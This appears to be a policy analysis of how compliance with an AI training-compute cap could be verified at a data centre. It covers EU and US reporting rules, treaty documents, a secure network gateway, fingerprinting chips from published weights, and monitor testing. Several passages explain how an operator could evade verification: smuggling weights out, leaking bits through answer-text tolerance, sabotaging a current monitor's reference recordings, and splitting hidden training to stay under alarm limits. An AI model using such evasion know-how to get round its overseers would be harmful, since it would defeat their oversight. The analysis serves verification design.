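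Larsen and Dean (2026) do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade it. That figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and they said in their blog post that they were not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the rule. Suppose the error is 6% of all the computing a company does. Under the 15% cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean consider, the true share might reach 21%, still far below the 64% in their example. At the example site, the same error would leave the work of 6,000 accelerators unexplained. In a year, those accelerators could do 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is below the threshold but well above half of it, and at 60% they would exceed it. The specimen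 list therefore requires a smaller error than a cap on research does.

### European and American reporting lists

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

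According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep a record of how it estimated the total. The developer may base the estimate on the hardware, for example by tracking GPUs, or on the model's architecture, provided that the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

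This margin is reasonable for deciding which companies need closer supervision, but it is much too wide for the example rule. Thirty per cent of the declared run is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost enough for a separate run at the threshold. Letting the developer choose one method also loses the chance to compare the two estimates. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes both methods and finds that standard methods are needed, partly because compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures.

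The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a documentation form that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Developers enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and describe in about 100 words how they measured or estimated it. If a hardware or computing provider has not supplied critical information, developers may enter "N/A" and explain what is missing. They also report a benchmark figure for the computation used in inference.

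At one kilowatt per accelerator, the declared run would use about 208,000 megawatt-hours, so rounding to 210,000 changes the figure by less than 1% and does little harm. An auditor with only the form could not check the figure, which is a larger problem. The form does not identify a particular meter, and the developer describes its own method. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, but the form cannot replace the job logs and checkpoints behind it. The code also requires protection against "unintended alterations", but this requirement would not stop a developer from deliberately altering its records.

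The form handles confidentiality better. It specifies who receives each item and sometimes gives recipients different levels of detail. For example, the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range. The AI Office must request its information and state the legal basis and purpose each time. The parties to a training agreement could also use separate columns for separate recipients, but they should not make disclosure depend on requests, because a new request between rivals can itself cause suspicion.

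These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the EU, which can demand more information from a company later and did not design the form for checks between hostile states. The code is also voluntary, though the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the documentation rules.

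The United States nearly adopted a reporting list of its own. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes American and European initiatives that used training compute to trigger reporting. In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed quarterly reports from companies acquiring very large computing clusters or planning training runs above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the example. The reports would have covered security measures, control of the weights and the results of safety tests. The proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Even a final rule would have left the government relying mainly on the companies' own answers.

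### Agreement, annex and site attachment

If a treaty named every cable in every data centre, its parties would have to renegotiate it whenever an operator rebuilt a hall. Nuclear safeguards divide the detail between several documents. A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons makes an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement sets out the main duties and the inspectors' rights, and subsidiary arrangements give the details of how to apply it. These arrangements have a general part for the whole country and an attachment for each facility.

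To prepare a facility attachment, the state gives the IAEA information about the plant's design, and inspectors check it on site. The attachment divides the plant into "material balance areas", where inspectors can account for all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or remains. It also specifies where they measure the material and sets out the details of records and inspections. The IAEA and the state can change these arrangements without amending the agreement, and they normally keep the attachments confidential.

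A data-centre hall could be the equivalent of a material balance area, with chip-hours in place of uranium or plutonium. The analogy is imperfect, because nuclear material remains available for a later measurement, whereas an hour of computing leaves only records. But the division of documents transfers well:

| Document | What it would contain for the example site |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The threshold, the method of counting FLOP, the claims to verify, and the verifier's right to every listed signal |
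| Technical annex | The eight entries, with units, sampling rates, permitted errors, file formats, retention times and trigger values |
| Site attachment | Floor plans, cable and network-link numbers, meter positions, accelerator serial numbers and reference recordings of permitted work |

The method for counting FLOP belongs in the agreement because it can decide whether a run is legal. If the parties let technicians decide how to count rollouts, a change to an annex could more than quadruple the counted size of some runs. Sampling rates belong in the annex because the right rate depends on the equipment. Meter positions differ between buildings, and a published floor plan could help an attacker.

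Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives an example of terms suited to the top level. It summarises Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their runs, and someone would have to be able to prove that the centres were running the code they claimed. These duties are easy to understand and could survive changes in technology. But without an annex, the two countries could argue over what counts as proof, much as the superpowers argued over what it meant to "impede" verification.

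Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would coordinate verification. Such a body could maintain the annex, but somebody has to stop the lower documents from weakening the agreement. The attachment might specify where a power meter goes, but it should not be able to exempt a hall from having one. Any exception, such as a small hall for classified work, should appear in the agreement or the annex, where both governments have to approve it openly.

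The timetable also needs to be stricter than in nuclear safeguards. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the target is to have subsidiary arrangements in force within 90 days of the main agreement. In that time, the example site could do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold. The attachments for the largest known sites should therefore be ready when the agreement takes effect. For any site without one, the annex could set strict default terms, such as a meter on every incoming cable and access to the whole job log. An operator that delayed the negotiations would have to disclose more in the meantime.

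## Channels the list leaves out

The specimen list covers eight sources of information about the example site. A real site has many others, such as engineers' laptops, radio noise from the servers and anything the operator publishes. Negotiators are unlikely to deal with them all in one sentence, such as "neither party shall use undisclosed channels", because people use "undisclosed channels" for at least three different problems, which need different remedies.

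### Three meanings of "undisclosed channel"

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling: the operator moves data by a path that nobody monitors | An engineer carries the weights from a hidden run out of the building on a portable drive | Guards, searches and one monitored exit for all network traffic |
| Withholding: the operator omits or scrambles data that the verifier thinks it is owed | After a software update, the job log uses codes that the verifier cannot read | A precise entry on the list, including definitions, permitted gaps and a fallback |
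| Leakage: the verifier learns something by a path that the operator did not agree to | The verifier's power meter secretly transmits the length of each training step as well as the monthly total | Equipment that shows the operator everything the verifier receives, and a rule about evidence from elsewhere |

In the SALT II dispute over withholding, the two governments disagreed about what the Soviet Union had to disclose, so better receivers would not have settled it. With smuggling, both sides agree that the weights of a hidden run should not leave the building, but it is hard to detect when they do.

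Leakage is the only one of the three that harms the operator. It can happen without spying, because an analyst may find a secret in data that the verifier received legitimately. It can also happen far from the site if the operator unknowingly publishes a secret.

A ban on "undisclosed channels" could therefore be read as prohibiting the engineer's drive, the unreadable codes or the verifier's satellites. The agreement should deal with each problem separately.

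### One gateway for all network traffic

Engineers can do most about smuggling and leakage through cables. Cankaya and colleagues' *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a "Secure Gateway Device" that every cable between the data centre and the outside world would pass through. A large site could use several.

The gateway would normally sit just inside the point where the site removes the encryption used on the internet, so it can read the traffic. Data travels in small blocks called packets, each with a header that contains addresses and other delivery information. An outgoing packet would go through these steps:

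1. Before the packet arrives, a device belonging to each side chooses a random number and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them into a shared one.
2. The gateway overwrites the header fields that the sending computer could have filled with almost any value. It puts shared random numbers in some and zeros in unused space, which erases any message hidden there.
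3. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot send a message through the pauses between packets.
4. A processor computes a fingerprint of the packet's contents, usually together with those of other packets, and sends it to the verifier along a separate optical fibre.
5. Equipment controlled by the operator re-times the fingerprints. Otherwise, the verifier's processor could send secrets through the timing.
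6. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the re-timing equipment has not altered the fingerprints.

The shared number in the first step works like a coin toss between people who do not trust each other. With four binary digits, it might look like this:

```
operator's number    1011
verifier's number    0110
shared number        1101   (1 wherever the two digits differ)
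```

The result is random as long as one side chooses its digits at random. The commitments prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The gateway cannot use fixed values because some header fields protect connections against hijacking only if outsiders cannot predict them.

The splitters let each side check equipment it does not trust. A splitter is a passive component that divides a beam of light in two, so it has no software to attack. Other components stop light from travelling backwards, so the operator can watch the verifier's fibre without interfering with it. Cankaya and colleagues prefer this arrangement to a processor that both sides have to trust, because a hostile state could build the chip with a flaw that inspectors would miss and nobody could repair later.

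The header and timing changes make smuggling harder, and the splitter on the verifier's fibre protects the operator against leakage. There still needs to be a rule for withholding, because the operator can refuse to produce the original data when the verifier picks a fingerprint.

### What the gateway depends on

Nobody has yet tested a complete gateway. The software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other engineers have built devices that rewrite headers at that speed, so matching it seems realistic. The designers expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want security specialists to attack the design.

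The design assumes the operator can produce the original data for every fingerprint. Many AI services send an answer one token at a time and wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. If the 60,000 customer accelerators generated 12 million tokens per second, the operator would have to store about 200 terabytes a day before compression or be able to recreate the exact traffic.

The gateway is also useless if data can leave another way. A pocket-sized drive can hold the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model, and computers can leak small amounts of data through radio signals, power lines and heat. The design relies on physical monitoring to cover these paths. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests having guards or cameras record who enters and which machines they touch, and having inspectors check the cabling. The verifier would also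 install sensors to detect suspicious radio and sound emissions, and these sensors would send it only an alarm.

Incoming messages from customers are another gap. The gateway fingerprints these messages but does not limit what they can contain, so someone outside could disguise instructions or training data as ordinary requests. Paraphrasing the requests might help, but it could also make the service worse.

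Diagnostic data sent out of a data centre, such as temperatures, fan speeds and power readings, needs a separate rule because recomputation cannot show whether a reading is genuine. An operator could hide a message in these figures. The agreement can limit how much of this data leaves the site, and the verifier can check samples of the fingerprinted traffic against that limit.

### How much could still get out

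The largest remaining channel is the text of the model's answers. If the verifier has to allow for rounding differences when it repeats a calculation, the operator can use that tolerance to send information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with recomputation, about 0.1 bits per token could escape. For 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in less than three days.

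The example site is slower, because it has 60,000 customer accelerators producing about 200 tokens per second each:

```
60,000 × 200 × 0.1      =  1.2 million bits per second
2 terabytes ÷ that rate  =  13 million seconds, or about 5 months
```

This is the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer. Even so, exact repeatability is valuable for more than checking the declared run. If the verifier could require identical answers, the operator could barely use this channel.

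An operator could also leak information by pretending that an accelerator had failed and choosing when to cut off its answer, but this channel is much smaller. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues use, the 100,000 accelerators would have about 48 failures a day in total. Each failure could carry about 13 bits, for a total of roughly 600 bits a day, or one line of text. That is far too little for a model's weights but might be enough for the result of a calculation.

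An operator could also break the example rule with a hidden run whose weights never leave the hall. The gateway makes it harder to export the run's results but does not stop the run, so the traffic entry on the specimen list cannot replace the job log, the supply-current recorders or the power meters. Cankaya and colleagues are working on additional taps inside the data centre that would capture some of the data used in the computation.

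### Chips identified from published weights

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, reported that published model weights can reveal what kind of chip generated their starting values. Treaty drafters would probably not have thought to list this channel. His report, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, covers six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. All six match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies match the previous generation, Hopper.

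The clue comes from a technical detail of how training begins. PyTorch, the most widely used software for generating random starting weights from a seed, divides the work among thousands of parallel workers on the chip. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives a simplified example of where the first worker's numbers end up:

| Number of workers | Positions filled by the first worker |
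|---|---|
| 40 | 1, 41, 81 and so on |
| 48 | 1, 49, 97 and so on |

The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement if the number of workers changes, and that number depends on the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper and Blackwell chips both use 2,048 workers per processing unit for large sets of weights. Hopper chips have 132 units, which gives 270,336 workers. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 units, depending on the version, which gives 303,104 or 311,296 workers.

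Training changes most of a model's weights, but a few can keep their starting values, such as any weights for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced these unchanged weights. He then tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search.

### The strength of the evidence

With six trillion attempts, some combinations will match well by luck. DePue's report estimates that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation, while the strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above.

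DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose hardware he already knew because the developers had disclosed the chips. His readings matched the disclosures in every case.

Two tests used physical chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another 16 rows were highly correlated, and training had partly changed the remaining eight, according to iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A Hopper H100 reproduced none of these rows, but it did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values from the older DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 could not. Changing the seed by one broke the matches. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested.

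AMD's MI300X chip is a possible alternative explanation. It normally has 304 processing units, but someone could switch off enough to leave 148 or 152, and DePue confirmed on a real chip that this gives the same arrangement. He ruled out this explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 values that AMD and Nvidia chips would calculate differently. Kasanmascheff reports that 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test did not rule out AMD chips for the other five models, though it seems unlikely that four companies would all configure their chips so strangely.

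Outside confirmation is limited. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results independently, but he does not name them. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code included data for five sets of weights, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

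The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reported in mid-November that the four companies had not commented in the sources it reviewed. A search of later news, up to early December, found no reply from any of them.

### What the weights do not show

The match identifies the hardware that generated the starting values. A developer could then move the model to other chips for training, or build a new model from an old one and inherit the old model's traces. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a further-trained version of it. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, is based on weights from the Hopper period but has a small part that matches Blackwell. A match of 1,385 standard deviations is therefore strong evidence of how someone generated the starting weights, but much weaker evidence of where most of the computation took place.

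The weights also do not show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, points out that the chips could have been in a foreign data centre, and Chinese companies use many such centres in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware believes it is not currently illegal for these companies to rent Blackwell chips abroad. DePue does not claim that anyone broke the export rules.

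His estimates of how many chips the developers used are weaker still. He assumes that the chips that generated the starting weights also did the training, at 35% of their rated speed and usually for two to three months. Early coverage by iXBT and Fakti gave 4,500 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for the five largest runs. The version of the report on the Unemployment Labs website gives 2,000–3,000 for Kimi K3, with a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000, and its best estimates for the five runs total about 6,600–9,250. The evidence about chip type does not depend on these figures, but the example rule concerns the size of a run.

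The method works only if a developer publishes the weights and some starting values survive training. DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A developer that has read his report can also change how it generates starting weights, so the method may recover less from future models.

### When weights contradict the inventory

Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* notes that little information is available about which hardware developers used to train which models. Published weights can therefore be useful to a verifier despite their limits. The agreement needs to specify what the verifier may do with such evidence.

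Suppose the inventory for the example site lists 100,000 Hopper chips. The operator publishes a model, and an outside researcher shows that its starting weights match Blackwell. The operator may have an undeclared data centre, but it may also have rented a few Blackwell chips for an afternoon or started from another company's model.

The agreement could forbid the verifier from using any signal not listed in the annex. The verifier then could not raise a finding from a model's published weights, even after newspapers had reported it. This rule would give the operator certainty and let it publish models without worrying about what someone might find in them. But the verifier's government would still see the reports. It might privately decide that the operator was cheating and leave the agreement without first asking the operator, which might have had an innocent explanation.

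The opposite rule would let the verifier collect anything not on the list and treat the weights as proof of a breach. That would be risky, because a verifier in a hurry could mistake suggestive evidence for proof. Press coverage of DePue's report shows how this can happen. The headline in Tom's Hardware describes an allegation that the models "were trained using banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs", whereas DePue writes that his evidence supports this inference "without proving" it.

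This rule would also penalise openness, because a developer that keeps its weights private gives researchers nothing to analyse. The rule would give developers a reason to stop publishing and the verifier a reason to hide extra sensors in its meters. If it applied to the operator as well, the operator could send data out by any path the drafters forgot.

As a middle course, the verifier could use unlisted evidence to question the operator but not to prove a breach. The verifier would show the operator the matching rows and ask which chips generated the starting weights, and where. The operator might produce a rental record showing that it used eight Blackwell chips for an hour, and generate the same weights on that type of chip while inspectors watched. If the explanation involved the example site, the verifier could compare it with the inventory and job log. The verifier would have to base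 any finding of breach on those listed records.

This seems the best of the three rules. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the underlying argument is that a party that wants to cheat secretly will be deterred if:

```
probability of detection × cost of getting caught  >  expected gain
```

Unlisted evidence raises the probability of detection, partly because the operator cannot know which traces someone will discover later. Requiring confirmation from listed signals protects an honest operator against a mistaken analysis. According to the same draft, a technical mismatch does not show whether cheating or a fault caused it, and treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

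One problem with the middle course is that sometimes the parties can't answer the question with any listed signal, for instance when the chips are in another country. They could then add a signal. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips will have to prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Such a location record could help check the operator's claim that it rented the chips abroad, although the parties would need to trust Nvidia or verify the record themselves.

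A verifier could also harass the operator with a stream of weak questions. In 2025, an anonymous analysis of published weights claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from one of Alibaba's. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the analysis relied on similarities in one group of weights, that Huawei denied the claim, and that the analysis later disappeared from the website where it was posted. An operator should not have to open its records for every such accusation. The agreement could require the verifier to disclose its method, show that the operator can repeat the analysis, and report the method's error rate on known cases. DePue's 24 checks are a good start on the last requirement.

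Some tips cannot meet that standard. If an employee tells the verifier that a hidden run took place in hall 3 on a certain night, the verifier cannot disclose how it knows without exposing her. It can instead include that night in its next selection from the job log without giving a reason.

### A clause for unlisted channels

Question-only status suits evidence that the verifier finds outside the site. It would be too lenient on an operator that uses an unlisted cable, or a verifier that puts an extra sensor in its meter. Inside the monitored area, both sides can inspect the equipment, so forbidding everything unlisted is practical. A short clause could combine the two rules:

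1. The operator may move data out of a monitored hall only by the paths named in the site attachment.
2. Equipment that the verifier installs may collect and transmit only the data named in the annex.
3. Either side may ask a question based on other lawfully obtained evidence, provided that it discloses the evidence and the method.
4. Such evidence cannot establish a breach unless a listed signal confirms it.

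The word "lawfully" could cause disputes, because rival states have different laws and spy on each other anyway. Clearer wording would name acceptable sources, such as published models, satellite images and voluntary statements by employees, and exclude devices hidden inside the site.

If a new trace proves reliable, the parties can move it onto the list. Adding starting weights would require only a small change. The run declaration already contains a fingerprint of the code, settings and random seed, and the operator could add the type of chip and software version it will use. The verifier could later regenerate the weights and compare the two sets in the jointly guarded facility, even for unpublished models.

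Other traces might be worth listing for the same reason. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance* describes inference tests on dozens of hardware and software combinations. In nearly all of them, the same set-up gave exactly the same numbers each time, while different set-ups differed in consistent ways. The post suggests that these differences could identify which set-up produced an output.

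Listing a trace warns the operator about it. An operator that knows the verifier will examine its starting weights can generate them on a declared chip and train elsewhere. But DePue has already published his method, so leaving this trace off the list would no longer hide it.

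## Testing the list, settling disputes and amending it

The parties should test the list in a working data centre before they sign, because a list that looks complete can still fail there. Negotiators of a nuclear test ban exchanged technical data at that stage. In January 1963, the Soviet Union gave the United States a list of 73 seismic stations. The two sides also exchanged figures for the background noise at sites where automatic stations might go, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Such noise can hide the signal of a small explosion.

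At the example site, the equivalent would be a rehearsal lasting several weeks. The inspectors would plant violations to see whether the list detects them, and the operator would run permitted work that might set off a false alarm.

| Entry | Planted violation that it should catch | Permitted work that it should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | An extra accelerator in a rack | A replacement for a broken accelerator |
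| Job log | A training job under a code for customer service | A crash and restart of the scheduler |
| Facility power | Training on 8,000 accelerators spread over six halls | A large batch of stored documents |
| Traffic commitments | An outgoing file that matches no declared work | Ordinary diagnostic data |
| Recomputation | A segment with weights altered by slightly more than the tolerance | A segment that includes a restart from a checkpoint |

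### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson distinguishes two ways a monitor can fail. It fails loudly when it raises alarms on permitted work, so inspectors know something is wrong. It fails silently when it misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so everything looks fine.

He produced both kinds with his program for supply current, which had found all 188 hidden episodes of training when its reference recordings were complete. The program learns from one set of recordings, and a second set fixes the alarm threshold, at a level that only 5% of the permitted windows exceed. Kimpson then made the recordings incomplete or added training to them:

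| Fault in the recordings | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets contained only answer generation | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| The first set contained only answer generation, and the second also contained idle time | Missed all 188 episodes, with no false alarms | Silent |
| Training made up 5% of the second set | Missed all the training in one run that shared the chip with inference | Silent |
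| Training made up 7% of the first set | Missed a full fine-tuning run but still caught a lighter kind of fine-tuning | Silent |

Honest inspectors could easily cause the failure in which the two sets differ. The program had not been trained on idle time and scored it as very unusual, so the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786 to let it through. That was high enough to let hidden training through too.

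Sabotage takes very little effort. The second set lasted about 28 minutes, and 90 seconds of training were enough to hide the run that shared the chip. The inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings without interruption.

### Known training as a test

A monitor that raises no flags may be working or broken. Inspectors can find out which by using a positive control, which means running known training to see whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one that had missed all 188 episodes flagged 0.17%, so a single control would have shown that it was broken.

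But the same control would not have exposed the sabotage. With 90 seconds of training in the second set, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but missed the run that shared the chip with inference. Ordinary training differs so much from permitted work that it stays above even a raised threshold. Kimpson concludes that a control has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training would. The inspectors should therefore bring several kinds of disguised training, though they can only test disguises somebody has thought of.

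Inspectors also need enough tests. If a monitor catches all n independent controls, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of such runs. That limit is about 10% after 30 successful tests and 1% after 300.

The same rule applies to false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised none in 0.475 hours of answering users, which is consistent with a rate of up to 3 ÷ 0.475 = 6.3 an hour. To show a rate below one false alarm per accelerator per year, the parties would need three accelerator-years of permitted work without an alarm, which 1,100 accelerators at the example site could provide in a day.

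But one day would not be enough, because permitted work can look different from day to day. Using a short recording from one session as the reference, Kimpson flagged 29% of the answer generation he had recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same session. A rehearsal should therefore cover several weeks, including a software update and a busy period.

### False alarms on 100,000 accelerators

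Kimpson measured one false alarm per accelerator every 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, and the 60,000 that serve customers would alone raise about 6,800, which is more than any inspectorate could investigate.

Kimpson made small adjustments to the number of unusual windows needed to start an alarm, from two out of three consecutive windows to five out of five. The monitor found every episode throughout, but the stricter rules still produced far too many false alarms for a large site.

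Pooling can help much more. The inspectors could ignore an alarm unless several of the eight accelerators in a server raise one in the same minute. If false alarms are independent, they rarely coincide:

| Accelerators in a server that must raise an alarm in the same minute | False alarms from the 60,000 customer accelerators | Hidden accelerators that could escape | Their output in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
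| 1 | 6,800 an hour | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 an hour | 7,500 | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 4 a day | 15,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | 1 every three to four months | 22,500 | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last two columns show the loss in sensitivity. An operator that knew the rule could use one accelerator fewer in each server than the rule requires, and a rule of three would let it reach nearly twice the threshold. Such a run would be slow because it would depend on the connections between servers, but the parties should not rely on that.

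A better method is probably to count how many accelerators are in alarm at any moment, because false alarms are short and a hidden run lasts for months. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for at most about 0.1% of permitted idle time. At the example site, that rate would put at most about 60 accelerators in alarm at once, while a hidden run would put 8,000 in alarm. A trigger of 600 would leave a wide margin for error, and 600 accelerators could do only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

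This depends on the false alarms being independent, and some would not be. If a software update changes how the customers' model draws current, thousands of accelerators may trigger false alarms together. Pooling more accelerators does not cancel an error they all share. Connecting one probe to several accelerators would save equipment, but Kimpson did not test it.

Longer windows also reduce false alarms, but the operator can exploit them too. If the trigger is an hour of continuous unrecognised work, the operator can train for 50 minutes, serve customers for ten and start again. The inspectors should therefore add up the unrecognised time over a week. The weekly limit has to be below about 6.6% of each accelerator's time, because 60,000 accelerators training for 6.6% of the time do as much work as 3,950 training continuously, which could reach half the threshold in a year.

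Sampling reduces the number of alarms but does not make them more reliable. Recorders on 1% of the accelerators would produce 1% of the false alarms but record only 1% of the hidden work. Sampling works well when a hidden run is large and less well as the run gets smaller.

### Three inspections or seven

Each of these choices trades missed violations against false alarms, and statistics cannot determine how many of either a government should accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in the test-ban talks. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites.

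In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviets later withdrew their offer, then offered two or three. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their figure to seven.

The American numbers had some scientific basis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the figure of 20 inspections came from the idea of inspecting 20% of the unidentified seismic events. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the country could accept seven inspections because scientists had lowered their estimate of how many earthquakes of a given size occurred in the Soviet Union. With fewer earthquakes to confuse with explosions, each inspection covered a larger share of the doubtful events.

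But the 20% share was a choice. Sampling at that rate gives a one in five chance of inspecting a single secret test, and about a two in three chance of inspecting at least one of five. Whether those odds would deter the Soviet government was a political question. Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides agreed on how to carry them out. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that both three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

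Rusk's testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963) is useful for anyone drafting such a number. He said that no system could be foolproof, so any undetected violation had to be too small to affect the military balance substantially. He also complained that the Soviets would discuss only the number, not "the number of what". He said that a hundred badly arranged inspections would give no assurance, and that the American offer depended on agreement about how to choose the sites, how large an area to search and how long to search it.

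Careless talk about the number of inspections also did damage. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations, held without an interpreter in 1962, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets apparently came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three, and the treaty that followed left underground tests legal.

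The parties to an AI agreement should write down three numbers together: the smallest hidden run the list must catch, the chance of catching it, and how many false inquiries an honest operator has to tolerate. For the example site, these might be half the threshold, 90% within six months and four inquiries a year. Engineers can then work out whether the eight entries achieve this. If the entries fall short, the governments have to pay for better signals or accept more risk.

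### From an alarm to a finding

Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or changed the work for a good reason.

The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, has a similar procedure for doubts about a camera or other sensor. Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1992), a country with a concern notifies all the members. The aircraft's owner repairs, adjusts or replaces the sensor if necessary and, on request, demonstrates it in flight. The matter goes to the treaty's commission only if doubts remain. This order makes sense because most equipment problems are accidental faults.

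For the example site, the steps could be:

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic query | Software sends the operator the time, the servers and the entry concerned | Same day |
| 2. Technical explanation | The operator identifies the job and explains the reading | 3 days |
| 3. Opening of a commitment | The operator hands over the job log for those hours, and the verifier checks it against the fingerprint | 2 days |
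| 4. Managed access | Inspectors visit under rules that protect secrets, and watch the same job run again | 5 days |
| 5. Joint commission | Officials from both sides receive a report of the facts and try to agree on what it means | 7 days |
| 6. Finding | The commission records an explanation, an equipment fault, a procedural violation or a breach | 1 day |

Suppose two servers in one hall show an hour of unrecognised work. The operator replies that its engineers were testing a new version of the customers' model. The test is listed in the job log, which matches its fingerprint. Inspectors then watch the new version run on the same servers and compare the current with the earlier recording. If the two match, the inspectors close the case and add the new version to the permitted work.

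The query reveals which servers had working recorders, so the inspectors have to move the recorders afterwards. The new recording could also contain training that raises the threshold, so the inspectors have to supervise the recording and run new positive controls.

The whole procedure takes up to 18 days. In that time, a hidden run on 8,000 accelerators would do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5% of the threshold, which seems tolerable. But the full site could do 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the inspectors should go straight to managed access if a large share of the site's work has no explanation.

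The commission also needs a rule for deadlock. Burr and Montford recall that Soviet negotiators at first insisted on an effective veto over inspections. A government suspected of a breach could use a veto to block any case that mattered. In Daley's imagined agreement, a jointly governed technical secretariat compares the records and requests managed access, and the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. If the commission cannot agree, the secretariat could still send its factual report to both governments, and each could then apply the consequences that the agreement allows.

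### Who has to prove what when a signal is missing

If all the signals have arrived, the verifier should have to prove a breach, because an operator cannot prove that it never did hidden training.

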